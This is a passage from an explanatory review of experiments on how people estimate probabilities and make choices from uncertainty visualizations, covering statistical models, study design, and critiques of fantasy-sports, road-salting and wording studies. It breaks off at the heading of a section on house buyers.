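Kale and colleagues used a separate model to measure each task. Both models use log odds because research on perception suggests that the brain represents probability on roughly that scale. The log odds of a probability p, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and −2.20 at 10%.

For estimates, the model is a straight line:

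$$\text{logit}(\text{estimate}) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(\text{true probability})$$

If a is 0 and the slope b is 1, estimates are correct on average. If a is still 0 but b is 0.5, a true 90%, which has log odds of 2.20, is estimated at log odds of 1.10, or 75%. The same person would estimate a true 60% at 55% and a true 10% at 25%. A slope below 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%. All the true answers in this experiment's main trials were above 50%, so a slope below 1 meant that people underestimated how much the player helped. The researchers preferred the slope to the average error because it is more sensitive to this kind of bias.

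For choices, the model is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that someone buys the player:

$$\text{logit}(\Pr(\text{buy})) = a + b \cdot E, \qquad E = \text{logit}(\Pr(\text{win with player})) - \text{logit}(0.815)$$

E measures the evidence for buying. It is 0 at the break-even chance of 81.5%, positive above it and negative below it. The model yields two measures:

$$\text{PSE} = -\frac{a}{b}, \qquad \text{JND} = \frac{\text{logit}(0.75)}{b}$$

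The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the amount of evidence at which the person buys half the time. The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the extra evidence needed for the person to buy 75% of the time.

Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 2. The PSE is −0.2 and the JND is 1.10/2, or 0.55. The log odds of 81.5% are 1.48, and subtracting 0.2 gives 1.28, or about 78%. This person buys half the time when the player gives a 78% chance of winning, and three quarters of the time when the chance is about 86%. At 81.5%, where a risk-neutral person would be indifferent, she buys 60% of the time. She is slightly more willing to buy than a risk-neutral person, and her choices are not very consistent.

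Suppose that the same person's estimates have a slope of 0.5 and, for simplicity, that she estimates the chance of winning directly. When the true chance is 78%, she reports about 66%. If she were risk neutral and acted on her reports, she wouldn't buy until the true chance reached 95%. But she already buys half the time at 78%. Either she enjoys the gamble, or she isn't using the number she reported when she chooses. The two models reveal the mismatch but don't show which explanation is right.

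A PSE away from zero may likewise reflect either a taste for risk or a mistake. The JND combines noise in reading the chart with noise in choosing. It can also mislead when researchers fit one curve to a whole group. If half the group always buys above 70% and the other half always buys above 90%, the group's curve rises slowly, as if choices were noisy, even though each person is perfectly consistent. Kale and colleagues avoided this by letting the curve vary from person to person.

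A slope and a PSE have no common unit, so researchers can't subtract one from the other and can only check whether the people or charts that do well on one measure also do well on the other. In this experiment, the chart that produced the least biased estimates didn't produce the least biased choices. When several charts perform about equally well, though, chance alone can rank them differently for each task.

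### Asking the same people or different people

An experiment can have each person do both tasks (a within-subjects design) or only one (a between-subjects design). Kale and colleagues used a within-subjects design for their two questions, and Oral and colleagues used a between-subjects design for theirs.

The comparison is much more precise when each person does both tasks, because people differ a lot from one another and this design compares each person with herself. If scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, an experiment in which 75 people do both is as precise as one that splits 300 people into two groups. Only having the same people do both tasks can show whether those who estimate badly are also those who choose badly.

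Doing one task may change how people do the other. In the sandwich shop experiment, estimating first made students' decisions more responsive to their chances.

Economists have studied this in games by asking players what they expect their opponents to do. In Rutström and Wilcox (2009), *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, pairs of people played the same game repeatedly. One player earned 19 by playing Up when the opponent played Left, 1 by playing Down when the opponent played Right, and nothing otherwise. The opponent earned 1 whenever the first player got nothing. Some participants reported probabilities for the opponent's next move and earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme that rewards honest reports. Others named the move they expected, without payment, and a third group reported no expectations.

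Paying players for probability estimates changed how they played, but only in the early rounds and only for the player with the lopsided payoffs. Asking players only to name the move they expected made no clear difference. Players who weren't asked for predictions needed about twenty rounds to form beliefs as accurate as those the paid group seemed to hold from the start.

Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, review this experiment along with six others, which disagree:

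| Experiment | Task | Effect of asking for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | Two-strategy game played repeatedly | None found |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 14 different games, each played once | None found |
| Ivanov | 12 different games, each played once | Little difference |
| Croson | Contributing to a shared fund | Lower contributions, with the gap closing by the end |
| Gächter and Renner | Contributing to a shared fund | Higher contributions, with the gap growing over ten rounds |
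| Wilcox and Feltovich | Contributing to a shared fund | None found |

Schotter and Trevino think that asking for beliefs is mostly harmless because it focuses attention much as higher stakes would, so people sooner reach the behavior they would have learned anyway. That fits the results of Croson and of Rutström and Wilcox, but not those of Gächter and Renner, where the effect grew. Schotter and Trevino's view is also less reassuring for researchers who study one-off decisions. An economist who studies how people play after fifty rounds can ignore an effect that lasts twenty, but a family deciding whether to flee a hurricane has no practice rounds, so researchers studying that choice should worry most about the early effects.

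The experiments that found no effect may also have been too small to detect one. All of these participants had to guess what another person would do, whereas someone looking at a chart of a player's chances is given most of the answer. Asking her for a probability may change her choice less, but we can't tell from the games whether it does.

Paying for both answers causes a separate problem, because participants can use one to insure against losing on the other. Someone who has bet on a team can report a low chance that it will win, so that she earns something if it loses. Blanco and colleagues, whose work Schotter and Trevino describe, tested this in a prisoner's dilemma by paying some participants for both their moves and their beliefs and others for only one of the two. Neither moves nor beliefs differed significantly between the groups. Still, paying for one answer chosen at random costs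 nothing and removes the temptation.

A sensible compromise is to have everyone do both tasks, half of them starting with the probability estimate and half with the choice. Researchers can then compare the two groups' first answers, which the other task can't have influenced. They can also use all the answers to see how each person's estimate relates to their choice, and compare the two orders to see whether the first task affected the second.

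### Deciding whether a difference is real

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same average score, so Oral and colleagues use bootstrap confidence intervals to estimate how much of a difference could be due to chance. A computer draws a new sample at random from the real participants, with some people appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researchers use a version that corrects for lopsided data, which is useful because many participants in their first experiment got a perfect score.

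Each of the 300 participants in that experiment answered 18 questions, and someone who always plays safe gives 18 similar answers. Treating all 5,400 answers as independent would make the interval far too narrow, so the computer has to resample people rather than individual answers.

Readers can also go wrong by comparing two intervals by eye. Suppose one group averages 0.70 and the other 0.76, each with an interval of plus or minus 0.04. The intervals overlap, but the difference between the groups is 0.06 plus or minus 0.057, an interval that just excludes zero. The interval for the difference, which the researchers also report, is the right one for comparing the groups.

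#### Many comparisons

Oral and colleagues made 14 comparisons in each experiment: one overall, two for the scenarios, three for the charts, six for combinations of scenario and chart, and two for the safe and do-nothing options. If the two tasks never differed and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The comparisons share participants, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A simple correction, the Bonferroni correction, is to use 99.6% intervals.

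The researchers didn't correct their intervals for multiple comparisons, and they say that any isolated finding is tentative. They put more weight on the agreement in direction among the comparisons in their second experiment. This agreement is only partly convincing, because the overall difference is an average of the differences in the two scenarios, and each of those is an average over three charts. If the overall difference is positive by luck, most of the others will probably be positive too. Repeating the experiment with new participants would give much better evidence.

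#### Significant in one case but not in another

Suppose the people who choose score 0.06 higher than the people who judge in the humanitarian scenario (interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.03 higher in the sports scenario (interval −0.02 to 0.08). The two differences are only 0.03 apart, and if the estimates are independent, the interval for that gap runs from −0.04 to 0.10. The gap could easily be zero, so these results don't show that the task matters for orphans but not for sports teams.

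The same reasoning applies when one experiment finds a difference and another doesn't. Oral and colleagues rightly say that they can't conclude that the effect differs between their scenarios or between their experiments. To show that an effect depends on the scenario, a study has to test whether the difference in one scenario differs from the difference in another.

#### Power and equivalence

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually express that size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With 150 people per group, close to the sizes in both experiments by Oral and colleagues, a comparison at the usual 5% level has 80% power only if d is at least about 0.32. If the true d is 0.2, conventionally considered small, power is about 41%, so the experiment will probably miss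 the difference. Reaching 80% power would take about 390 people per group for a d of 0.2 and about 1,570 for a d of 0.1.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 150 people per group, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least 0.23. If the true d is 0.1, every significant estimate in the right direction is more than double the true value.

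Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two tasks give the same answers. An equivalence test asks about that directly. The researchers first decide which differences are too small to matter, for example any d between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that the tasks are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that range. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

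With two groups of 150, an experiment would pass this test only about 7% of the time, even if the tasks were identical. The 90% interval extends 0.19 on either side of the observed difference, so it fits inside the range only if the observed d is almost exactly zero. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 430 people per group. Oral and colleagues were therefore right to describe their first experiment as inconclusive. It is weak evidence against a large difference and almost no evidence about a small one.

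### When does an answer count as an error?

All the accuracy measures above depend on a benchmark, and the participants may not know what it is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that an experimenter can't call an answer biased unless a rational person who read everything perfectly could have worked out the best answer from the information participants had. Otherwise, the participants had to guess what the experimenter wanted, and their guesses will have differed.

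A participant needs to know which actions are available, what might happen, how the information she sees relates to what might happen, and how each combination of action and outcome will be scored. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study about booking flights that may be delayed. If booking earns $0.50 when the flight is on time and loses $1 when it is late, while not booking loses $0.50 when it is on time and earns $0.80 when it is late, booking is the better choice only if the chance of a delay is below 36%. If every wrong choice instead costs $0.50, the cutoff is 50%. When the chance of a delay is 40%, the right choice is not to book under the first set of payoffs and to book under the second. A participant who doesn't know the payoffs doesn't know which of these problems she is solving, so neither choice can be counted as a mistake.

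The experimenter should grade a choice by whether it had the higher expected payoff when it was made, not by its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella on a day with a 60% chance of rain hasn't made an error just because the day stays dry.

If the problem is fully specified, poor performance must have one of a few causes. In the flight study, people might have started with the wrong idea of how often flights are late, misread the display, combined the two incorrectly, or drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to book. They might also have misunderstood the instructions. No design can rule this out, so the result of any test of a bias also depends on whether people understood the task.

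Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 studies of people making decisions with advice from AI systems. The standard was relevant to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to find the best answer. In 25 of the 39, the researchers graded answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants.

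The experiment by Kale and colleagues meets this standard well for choices. Participants knew the payoffs, the charts showed the odds, and a real bonus was at stake. The experiments by Oral and colleagues meet it less well. Participants saw every probability and payoff and practiced reading them, but the researchers deliberately didn't tell them that the "best" option meant the one with the highest expected value, because they wanted to see which strategies people would use spontaneously.

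Hullman and colleagues object to some of the conclusions people draw from such experiments, but not to the experiments themselves. Because participants were assigned a question at random, a difference between the groups is still an effect of the question. One group's picks were closer to the highest expected value, but that doesn't mean the other group decided badly.

This standard may exclude most decisions that people care about. *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design* (2025) notes that most decisions have no formal definition of correctness and therefore no definite best answer. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can still study such decisions but should describe what people do without grading it.

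In *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, Kale (2025) identifies a drawback of following the standard. Experimenters who specify a problem fully usually assign people payoffs without finding out what those people value. The bus experiment was an exception, because its designers based the payoffs on a survey of passengers' preferences. Kale also warns against directly comparing his earlier experiment with the one by Oral and colleagues, because they differ in the options, the payoffs and what people had to read from the charts. If one experiment finds that people choose better than they judge and another finds the reverse, any of these differences could be the reason.

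*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) gave participants a fully specified decision problem. They played an electric grid operator who sees a wind forecast and decides whether to switch off a circuit to prevent a fire. A correct action earned 5 cents, switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on in winds above 50 mph cost 10 cents. If p is the chance of such winds, switching off is worth 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving it on is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, so a risk-neutral person should switch off when p is above 35%. Before the trials began, the researchers explained the payoffs and forecasts and checked that participants understood them. They didn't reveal the outcome of each trial, so that participants couldn't learn from it. They used simulations to choose a sample of 300 people for the first experiment, each of whom saw 36 forecasts.

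But these participants only made decisions. Specifying the problem fully is harder when comparing decisions with judgments, because judges who earn money according to the option they name have a stake in the outcome, which is one of the features that make a task a decision. Paying only the people who decide doesn't help, because the two groups would then differ in both the question they answer and whether they are paid.

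One solution is to tell both groups that the best option is the one with the highest expected value, and to pay neither group by results. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from the question they were asked, not from different ideas of what "best" means. But the experimenter could no longer learn much about people's own attitudes to risk, because anyone who followed the instructions would have to ignore those attitudes. Studying them as well would require a third group that decides without being told what counts as best.

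## Do people who estimate probabilities well also choose well?

The fantasy sports experiment by Kale and colleagues gives the best evidence on this question, because every participant estimated a probability and made a paid choice from the same chart in each round. Their estimates were usually too low, but their choices were better, and many of the people who estimated badly chose well. Several explanations fit that result, and some have more to do with the experiment's design than with how people think.

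### How the experiment worked

Kale and colleagues recruited 879 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two of the 34 rounds had obvious answers because the player made no difference to the team in one and was almost certain to improve it in the other. The researchers dropped everyone who failed either of these checks, and then 21 people whose data their models couldn't handle, which left 622.

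The other 32 rounds came in two blocks of 16. Each block had eight players, whose chances of raising the team's score ranged from 55% to 95%. Participants saw each player twice per block, once with narrowly spread scores and once with widely spread ones. In one block the charts also had lines marking the average scores, because Kale and colleagues suspected these lines would lead people to compare the averages and overlook the uncertainty.

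Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart. An interval is a bar that covers 95% of the possible scores. A density plot is a curve that is higher where scores are more likely. A quantile dotplot stacks 20 dots along the scale, each standing for a 5% chance. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation that shows one possible score after another.

Participants earned $1, plus 8 cents for every million above 150 million in their game account, and the average payment was $2.24 for 16 minutes. After each round, a computer simulated the game, and participants saw whether they had won the award and how much money they had. They were not paid for good estimates and got no feedback on their estimates.

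### Why the two questions need different numbers

If p is the chance of winning with the player, buying is worth (3.17p − 1) million on average and keeping the old team is worth 1.585 million, so the break-even chance is 81.5%. A player who gives the team that chance would raise its score 74 times out of 100. A player who gives it a 78% chance of winning would raise its score about 71 times out of 100, so the right response is to answer 71 and keep the money. Someone who had learned the cutoff of 74 but applied it to the chance of winning would buy this player by mistake.

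The choice was also easier to read off the charts than the probability. With a dotplot, a participant could count how many of the new team's 20 dots lay past the line at 100 points and buy if at least 17 did. To estimate how often the new team would outscore the old one, she would have had to compare each of those dots with each of the old team's 20.

Because the spread varied, the distance between the averages of the two distributions was a poor guide to a player's worth. A player who would raise the score 95 times out of 100 adds about 8 points to the average when scores are narrowly spread, while one who would raise it only 72 times out of 100 adds about 9 points when they are widely spread. Someone who looked only at the distance would prefer the second player, though only the first is worth buying.

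### What people estimated and what they bought

Participants underestimated the player's effect with every kind of chart. The table shows the average error for charts without average lines, the bias of participants' choices (how far their buying cutoff was from the break-even point), and how sensitive those choices were to differences between players.

| Chart | Average error in estimates (percentage points) | Where its choices were among the least biased | Sensitivity of choices |
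|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 | Narrow spread, with average lines | Highest |
| Density plot | 12.4 | Both spreads, without average lines | Middle |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | 14.0 | Neither | Lowest |
| Interval | 14.8 | Wide spread, without average lines | Middle |

The average lines made little difference. They changed the estimates by 1.5 points or less and the buying cutoff by about 2 points.

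Kale and colleagues conclude that the best chart for estimating isn't the best for choosing, but their results support this only for bias. Dotplots gave the best estimates, while density plots without lines gave the least biased choices overall. Dotplots also came first for sensitivity in choices. The best and worst charts differed in sensitivity by only about one percentage point, so neither ranking deserves much weight on its own. Still, a designer would get much the same answer from both tasks about which chart helps people tell good players from bad ones.

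The spread of the scores mattered more than the kind of chart. With narrowly spread scores and no average lines, the average participant bought half the time when the player gave about an 82% chance of winning, almost exactly the break-even point. With widely spread scores, they did so at about 72%, which is 9.5 points too low. Buying at 72% is worth 0.30 million less than keeping the old team, though the mistake costs only 2.4 cents in real money.

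A likely reason people bought earlier when the spread was wide is that the distributions looked further apart. A taste for gambling can't explain it, because the payoffs were the same and only the chance of winning should have mattered. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description of their strategy, 275 (62%) mentioned the distance between the distributions without mentioning the spread, and only 35 said they judged the distance relative to the spread. These self-reports leave out anything people did without noticing, and 129 people said they switched strategies partway through.

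The overbuying is odd because people who underestimate how much a player helps should buy too seldom. If the average errors applied at the break-even point, where the right answer is 74, participants would have answered between 59 and 65. A risk-neutral person who believed that would not have bought the player. Yet participants bought at about the right time when the spread was narrow and too early when it was wide.

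Kale and colleagues found the same mismatch within individuals. They plotted each person's bias in estimating against the bias and sensitivity of that person's choices. Many people who estimated poorly had a buying cutoff close to the break-even point and responded to small differences between players. People whose choices were more sensitive to the evidence also tended to have less biased cutoffs.

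### Why poor estimators might still choose well

Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different rules of thumb for the two tasks, in line with the distinction between perceiving a probability and weighting it in a choice. But the usual decision weights don't fit the data very well. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and leaving out loss aversion, buying at the break-even point is worth about 1.10 million and keeping the old team about 1.33 million. A typical person from that experiment would therefore have waited for a better player, and with loss aversion for an even better one. When the scores were widely spread, participants instead bought players who fell short of the break-even point.

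It remains plausible that people used different rules of thumb for the estimate and the choice, even if decision weights aren't the reason. In their descriptions, 160 people (36%) said they judged the chance of winning the award, which suits the choice but not the estimate. Kale and colleagues suspect that some people confused this chance with the probability they were asked to estimate, and that this contributed to the low estimates. But the chance of winning was always the higher of the two, so someone who read it correctly and reported it by mistake would have answered too high.

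Wu and colleagues think that participants had most of the information but struggled to report it. Calibrating the estimates greatly improved their score, and participants' real choices were nearly optimal compared with the calibrated estimates. This casts doubt on the idea that people perceived one probability and acted on another.

Someone could even choose perfectly without ever estimating well. Suppose she halves the log odds of every true probability. Her answers would then run from about 52% for the worst player to 81% for the best, with a borderline player at 63%. If she buys whenever her estimate is above 63%, she makes the right choice every time, because her cutoff fits her own scale. Wu and colleagues corrected the answers of a whole group at once, so their calibration can't show how many individuals were like this.

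The experiment made it easier to find a good cutoff than to correct an estimate. Participants could see their balances fall when they bought too many players, but they never found out if they were underestimating every player. The feedback was also noisy. A purchase that loses 0.30 million on average ends in either a gain of 2.17 million or a loss of 1 million, so 32 rounds were probably enough to learn a rough cutoff but not an exact one. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that paying participants only for their choices may also have contributed to the mismatch, and that they can't separate this effect from a real difference between how people perceive probabilities and how they weight them.

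Doing both tasks in each round may also have changed how people did them. Kale and colleagues suggest that the extra work pushed participants towards simple strategies, such as counting the dots past the line. Only 19 of the 121 people who saw the animations and described a strategy said they counted how often the two scores changed order, although that is the best way to estimate the number they had to report. People who only had to estimate might have made more effort.

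There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about the results for individuals. Each person made only 32 scored yes-or-no choices, and the researchers' models compensate by pulling each person's results towards the group average. Some people who chose badly will therefore appear to have chosen better than they did, because the typical participant chose fairly well, at least when the spread was narrow. The researchers had to leave out 17 people who gave only one or two different estimates. These were some of the worst estimators, and their choices would have been among the most interesting to examine. The two tasks are also measured on different scales, so "poor at estimating" and "good at choosing" don't refer to the same standard.

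The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can choose well even when their probability estimates are biased, but much weaker evidence that they hold one probability for estimating and another for choosing.

### Experts who estimated and predicted

Petroleum explorers estimate probabilities as part of their job, so their forecasts might be expected to agree with their estimates. Milkov's *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* surveyed 104 of them about eleven planned wells, some of which companies drilled in late 2018 and 2019. Most had a master's or doctorate and more than 16 years in the industry. They estimated each well's chance of success and also made outright forecasts, such as whether it would succeed.

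Different explorers gave the same well very different chances of success, and their average estimates hardly distinguished successful wells from dry ones. Their outright forecasts were only slightly better than random guesses. Explorers who had worked on a prospect or seen a company's private data about it did worse on average than those who had only the public information in the survey. Milkov calls many of these results preliminary because they rest on small datasets, and eleven wells are too few to rank anyone's skill with confidence.

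Park and colleagues mention these explorers, many of whom forecast success for wells they had given less than a 30% chance. This may be because their work rarely requires them to forecast success or failure. Suppose that a well costs $10 million to drill and has a 25% chance of finding oil worth $100 million. Drilling it would earn $15 million on average after the cost of drilling, so a company should drill it even though it will probably fail. An explorer used to recommending such wells might say "success" to mean "worth drilling", which is a decision rather than a forecast. The explorers could equally have been optimistic, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right. Few of the explorers estimated probabilities well, so the survey also can't show whether good estimates lead to good forecasts.

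### Salting roads with the probability in plain sight

Road-salting experiments show people the probability on a screen, so they don't have to estimate it. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a version in which students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to 32°F or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting costs less on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. At the end, the students received a real dollar for every $1,000 above the balance they would have had if they had salted every night.

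One group of students saw only the forecast temperature. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation from a computer program that applied the 16.7% rule. For the students who started with the more accurate forecasts, LeClerc compared the expected cost of their decisions with the lowest possible. The excess was $223 a night for those who saw percentages, $205 for those who saw days out of 100, $293 for those who got recommendations and $330 for those who saw only the temperature. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) likewise report in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* that information about uncertainty leads to better salting decisions.

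Knowing the probability helped, but students still made many poor choices. On nights when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the exact percentage failed to salt 65% of the time. Those who described a cutoff for salting put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. At a 25% chance, a student with that cutoff would skip the salt and face an expected penalty of $1,500 to save $1,000. LeClerc notes that people often gamble when every option involves a loss, which would raise their cutoff. But it is at least as likely that most students never calculated the cutoff, since only 2 of the 155 who saw the chance of freezing described weighing the cost of the salt against the penalty.

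People here had perfect information about the probability but used a poor cutoff, whereas people in the fantasy sports study estimated poorly but found a roughly suitable one. Good choices need both a sense of which cases are more likely and a sensible cutoff, and an accurate estimate does not provide the cutoff.

The students also estimated each night's low temperature, but this doesn't reveal much about whether good estimators choose well. A temperature isn't a probability, and two people who both expect 34°F may disagree about the chance of 32°F. LeClerc used these estimates to identify careless participants and removed the 20 with the largest errors before analyzing the choices, so the analysis could not detect any link between very bad estimates and bad choices.

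### Inferring the judgment from the choice

In the experiment with the Red Cross and the alpacas, reported in *Examining Effort in 1D Uncertainty Communication Using Individual Differences in Working Memory*, Castro, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2021) found that dotplots and density plots led to more accurate judgments than intervals, written descriptions or a single average. But participants were deciding whether to send blankets, as Oral and colleagues point out, so the study belongs with the evidence about choices. Its ranking also differs from that of Kale and colleagues, who found that intervals without average lines were among the charts that biased choices least when scores were widely spread. Since two studies of choices can disagree about intervals, it is less surprising that results for estimates and choices differ.

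An earlier alpaca experiment shows the drawback of not asking participants for the probability. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) used the payoffs from the road-salting task. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, and a freezing night without them cost $6,000. The 90 participants in the first experiment saw dotplots of the night's forecast lowest temperature, and Padilla and colleagues worked out the forecast at which each person stopped sending blankets. A risk-neutral person would stop at 33.94°F.

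Someone who sends blankets at forecasts up to 35°F, where the chance of freezing is only about 7%, may have misread that chance as 17% or may mind a dead alpaca as much as a loss of $15,000. But the average participant sent blankets too rarely, as the students did with salt, so concern for the animals can't have been the main influence.

In a later block, each forecast came with a note saying whether scientists had high, medium or low confidence in it. Participants were more cautious when confidence was lower, although the dots were the same. Their attitude to risk may have changed, or they may have reasonably taken low confidence to mean that the temperature was more uncertain than the dots showed. If the forecast is 34°F, the dots put the chance of freezing at about 16%, just under the cutoff for sending blankets. Someone who thinks the temperatures should be 50% more spread out would put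 it at 25%, and should send the blankets. Asking participants for the chance of freezing would have shown whether the note changed their beliefs or only their decisions.

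## Does changing only the wording of the question change the answer?

When one group of people states a percentage and another picks an option, their answers can differ because of the question or because of the form of the answer. Showing everyone the same options and changing only the question rules out the form as the cause. Researchers have done this with two pairs of questions: "What is the best option?" and "What do you choose?", and "Who is more likely to win?" and "Who will win?" The second question in each pair asks for more commitment, either to an option or to a definite outcome. People asked who will win were much more likely to name the side they wanted than people asked who was more likely to win. People asked what they choose may have been a little less inclined to do nothing, but the evidence for that is thin.

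### Naming the best option or choosing one

Oral and colleagues ran two experiments with the first pair of questions and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They recruited 300 people for the first experiment and 301 for the second through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered 18 questions, one for every combination of three charts, two scenarios and three levels of difficulty. The charts were quantile dotplots, density plots and bars whose width showed the exact probability.

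About half of the participants read "What is the best option for a team owner?" or, in the scenario about a fictional country trying to get supplies to war orphans, "What is the best option for Syldavia?" (the country's name). The rest read "What do you choose?" Everyone received the same hourly pay and the same instruction to be as accurate as possible.

The researchers expected that people making decisions would do nothing and play safe more often than people judging probabilities, because earlier work had linked both habits to decisions. They didn't predict which group would be more accurate, since earlier studies had mixed results.

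The first experiment was inconclusive on every comparison, and it was a rather weak test. Many participants scored perfectly, which left no room for one group to do better than the other. The same sets of options reappeared with different charts or scenarios, and one participant commented that it became easy to remember earlier picks. The best option always had the second-highest chance of success, though on easy questions it shared that chance with an obviously worse option. Someone who noticed this could have scored almost perfectly with very little weighing of payoffs against probabilities.

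The second experiment used new probabilities and payoffs for each question. The best option was now only the third most likely to succeed on medium questions and the fourth most likely on hard ones. If the chances were evenly spaced in log odds, as the description of the method implies, the best option on a hard question had a 43% to 50% chance of success, compared with 90% for the safe option. The researchers also shortened the training, told participants that they didn't need to calculate anything, and made the wording more emphatic by beginning each question with "Consider that this is your judgment" or "Consider that this is your decision."

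This time the people who chose were somewhat more accurate and picked the do-nothing option less often. The two groups picked the safe option about equally often. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged / people who chose | 142 / 158 | 146 / 155 |
| Accuracy (12 comparisons) | Higher for those who chose, by 0.01 to 0.09 | Higher for those who chose, by 0.06 to 0.22 |
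| Doing nothing | Gap of 0.12 at most | More common among those who judged, by 0.22 |
| Playing safe | Gap of 0.12 at most | More common among those who judged, by 0.05 |

These effects are small. If d is 0.19, there is about a 55% chance that a randomly selected person who chose would outscore a randomly selected person who judged.

These estimates are also uncertain. With groups of this size, a 95% interval extends about 0.23 on either side of each figure, so the largest accuracy gap in the second experiment and the gap in doing nothing are each compatible with anything from no difference to a d of 0.45. This is a rough calculation, and the researchers' bootstrap intervals will differ a little, but it shows why they call their evidence "suggestive".

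The data are too imprecise to show that the wording matters only when the questions are hard, or only when the wording is emphatic. The accuracy gaps average about 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second. The difference between those averages is 0.11, with an interval of about ±0.32, so the changes to the design may have made no difference. If both experiments measured the same underlying effect, the best estimate is a d of about 0.11, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.27.

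### Where the extra accuracy came from

Some of the accuracy gap comes from the difference in how often participants did nothing. The do-nothing option scored only 0.17 on average, so a participant who switched to another option would usually score higher.

Suppose that people who judge do nothing on 12% of questions, people who choose do nothing on 8%, and both groups average 0.80 when they pick one of the other four options. The people who judge then average 0.724 overall, and the people who choose average 0.749. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, that is a d of 0.17, about as large as the typical gap in the second experiment, even though the groups in this example differ only in how willing they are to leave things as they are.

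Oral and colleagues recognize that the do-nothing choices may explain their accuracy result. Their data are public, so it would be easy to check how often each group found the best option and how well each did on the questions where they chose to act. If the gap disappears in the second comparison, the wording changed people's willingness to act, but if it remains, there is a better case that choosing made people think harder.

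The researchers' explanation is that feeling responsible for the orphans made people pay closer attention. People who took longer were somewhat more accurate in both groups and both experiments (correlations of 0.18 to 0.30), so extra effort could plausibly have raised scores. But careful people may take longer and do better whatever the question, so these correlations don't show that a sense of responsibility made anyone more careful.

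The participants' comments aren't much help either. Oral and colleagues quote a participant as evidence that some people calculated expected values only in the humanitarian scenario. This person tried to balance "the profits/help for the kids" with the chance of "winning/the goods arriving on time." But profits and winning belong to the sports scenario, so this person seems to have used the same strategy in both.

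Another possibility is that many participants hardly noticed which question they had. In the second experiment, 17 of the 146 people who judged used words such as "choose" or "decide" to describe what they did, as did 19 of the 155 who chose. The researchers think these words reflect the format, since everyone was picking from a list. They may be right, but then people who judged may also have felt that they were making a decision. A bad answer had no consequences in either task, so only a sentence on the screen could make one task feel more like a decision than the other.

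### What the two wordings compare

"What is the best option for a team owner?" differs from "What do you choose?" in three ways. It asks for an evaluation rather than a choice, it is about somebody else rather than "you", and it contains the word "best", which invites people to look for a correct answer. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters. Asking "What is the best option for you?", which calls for a personal evaluation, or "What would you choose for a team owner?", which calls for a choice on somebody else's behalf, would help separate them.

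Neither group estimated a probability. Someone naming the best option has to read five probabilities, weigh them against gains and losses, and compare the results, which is most of the mental work of making a decision. The experiments therefore test only whether people who have worked out the best option would also pick it for themselves. Even a large wording effect would tell us little about whether people who read forecasts well make good choices.

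An average gap of zero wouldn't show that the wording has no effect. A question about "you" could make one person more careful and another more timid, and these changes could cancel out in the averages. Each participant saw only one version, so we can't compare one person's answers to both.

The researchers conclude that judgments "cannot be safely used as proxy tasks for decision making," which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They decided in advance to count their main hypothesis, that judgment is a poor stand-in for decision, as supported if any one of five narrower hypotheses held. Those five covered all 14 comparisons, which were not corrected for multiple testing, so the main hypothesis had many chances to be supported by luck.

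A judgment task can be a useful stand-in for a decision task even if the two give different scores. Suppose a designer wants to know which of two charts helps people make better decisions, and tests the charts by asking people which option is best. If people score 0.02 lower on the judgment task with both charts, the designer still picks the right chart. The designer would pick the wrong one only if one chart were better for judging and the other for choosing. In the second experiment, the people who chose scored higher with every kind of chart, so the direction of the gap gives no sign of such a reversal.

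The gap was clearest for the probability bars. Oral and colleagues consider this result consistent with Kale and colleagues' finding that intervals led to good choices. But Oral and colleagues replaced intervals with probability bars because intervals don't show probabilities directly, so the agreement is weak support for either result.

### House buyers and estate agents

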